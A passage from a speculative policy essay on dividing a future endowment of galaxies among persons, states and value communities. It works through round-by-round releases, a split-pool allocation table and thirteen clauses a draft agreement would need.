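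But groups can compete for every later round by growing. Suppose each round releases 100 galaxies in equal shares to everyone then alive, and in the first, value X gets 50, Y 30 and Z 20. If the holders of Y triple their numbers within a century and the others don't grow, the second round gives Y about 56, X 31 and Z 13. Taking each new person's claim out of a parent's or creator's share would prevent this, but it would give later generations less of a fresh start.

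Early winners could also use their first galaxies to influence the next round, or to seize galaxies not yet released. Someone would have to guard nine-tenths of the endowment for a very long time, probably with a night-watchman AI. The critic accepts that later rounds would have to adjust somewhat for what people already hold. If every generation had to negotiate the formula from scratch, the result might look like Alaska's budget fight with much higher stakes. The original rule should set a default formula that applies in every round unless a large majority agrees on another.

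### A split pool

A split pool gives each kind of holder a fixed fraction. Suppose persons receive 50% of the 1,000 galaxies, states receive 30%, divided by population, and communities receive 20%, divided by membership. Each person then gets five galaxies, each state gets three per resident and each community gets two per member. If the largest group in each state directs that state's share, the totals are as follows.

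| Part | Values X | Values Y | Values Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 250 | 150 | 100 | 500 |
| States | 180 | 90 | 30 | 300 |
| Communities | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 530 | 300 | 170 | 1,000 |

Z gets 30 fewer galaxies than it would if persons held everything, and 70 more than if states did. All of the difference comes from the states' part, since the persons' and value communities' parts follow head count. If two holders of Y in State B switched to Z, control of B's galaxies would pass from Y to Z. Y's total would fall from 300 to 196 and Z's would rise from 170 to 274, a shift of 104 galaxies, compared with 300 if states held everything and 20 if persons did.

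The main advantage of splitting is that no single failure makes anyone lose their whole share. A person who sells her own five galaxies still has a share in those held by her state and her community. If a dictator takes over State C, its residents lose control of three galaxies each instead of ten.

The states' part also persuades governments to sign. The cautious ruler of State A, who had a 40% chance of seizing all the galaxies and logarithmic values, would settle for about 16 galaxies. Since A has 60% of the people, a states' part of 2.7% would be enough. A ruler with the same chance and linear values would want about 401 galaxies, which would require a states' part of 67%. At 30%, State A controls 180 galaxies, which is far more than the cautious ruler needs but less than half of what the linear ruler wants. Negotiators should therefore find out how the rulers value additional galaxies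 before settling on a figure such as 30%.

The communities' part is the easiest to drop, because it doesn't change the totals here and people who want to pool galaxies can lend them. Its main use is to give groups some common property even when members are too busy or too selfish to contribute.

### Clauses a draft would need

A complete draft of a combined scheme would have to do at least the following:

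1. Define the endowment as whatever proves reachable, and express each share as a fraction of it with a mix of distances.
2. Fix the fractions for persons, states and communities, and divide each part by head count, so that nobody gains by splitting or merging.
3. Name a registration date that has already passed, and provide for late claims.
4. Put the states' part for stateless people, and the communities' part for people who join none, in their own names.
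5. Say which galaxies are inalienable, treat very long leases as sales, and cap what one holder may accumulate.
6. Limit the length of loans to communities, and set out how members withdraw.
7. List the conditions on states, and say what happens to a state's part after a coup or a breakup.
8. Publish the standard for recognizing a community, and let those refused appeal to a court.
9. Lock children's shares until adulthood, and require anyone who creates a person or a digital mind to endow it from their own share.
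10. Let members and residents dismiss whoever administers their galaxies, including an AI system.
11. Set the release dates and the default formula for each round, and appoint someone to guard what remains.
12. State the limits that bind every holder, such as bans on slavery and extortion, and say who enforces them.
13. Say who can amend the rule, and what applies if the parties can't agree.

The amendment clause needs particular care because it determines how long the other clauses last. Seventeen years after promising Alaska Natives the right to sell their shares, Congress took that right away, and a simple majority in Alaska can change the dividend every year. A reasonable compromise would let a large majority change release dates or enforcement, but nobody could reduce a person's registered share without their consent.
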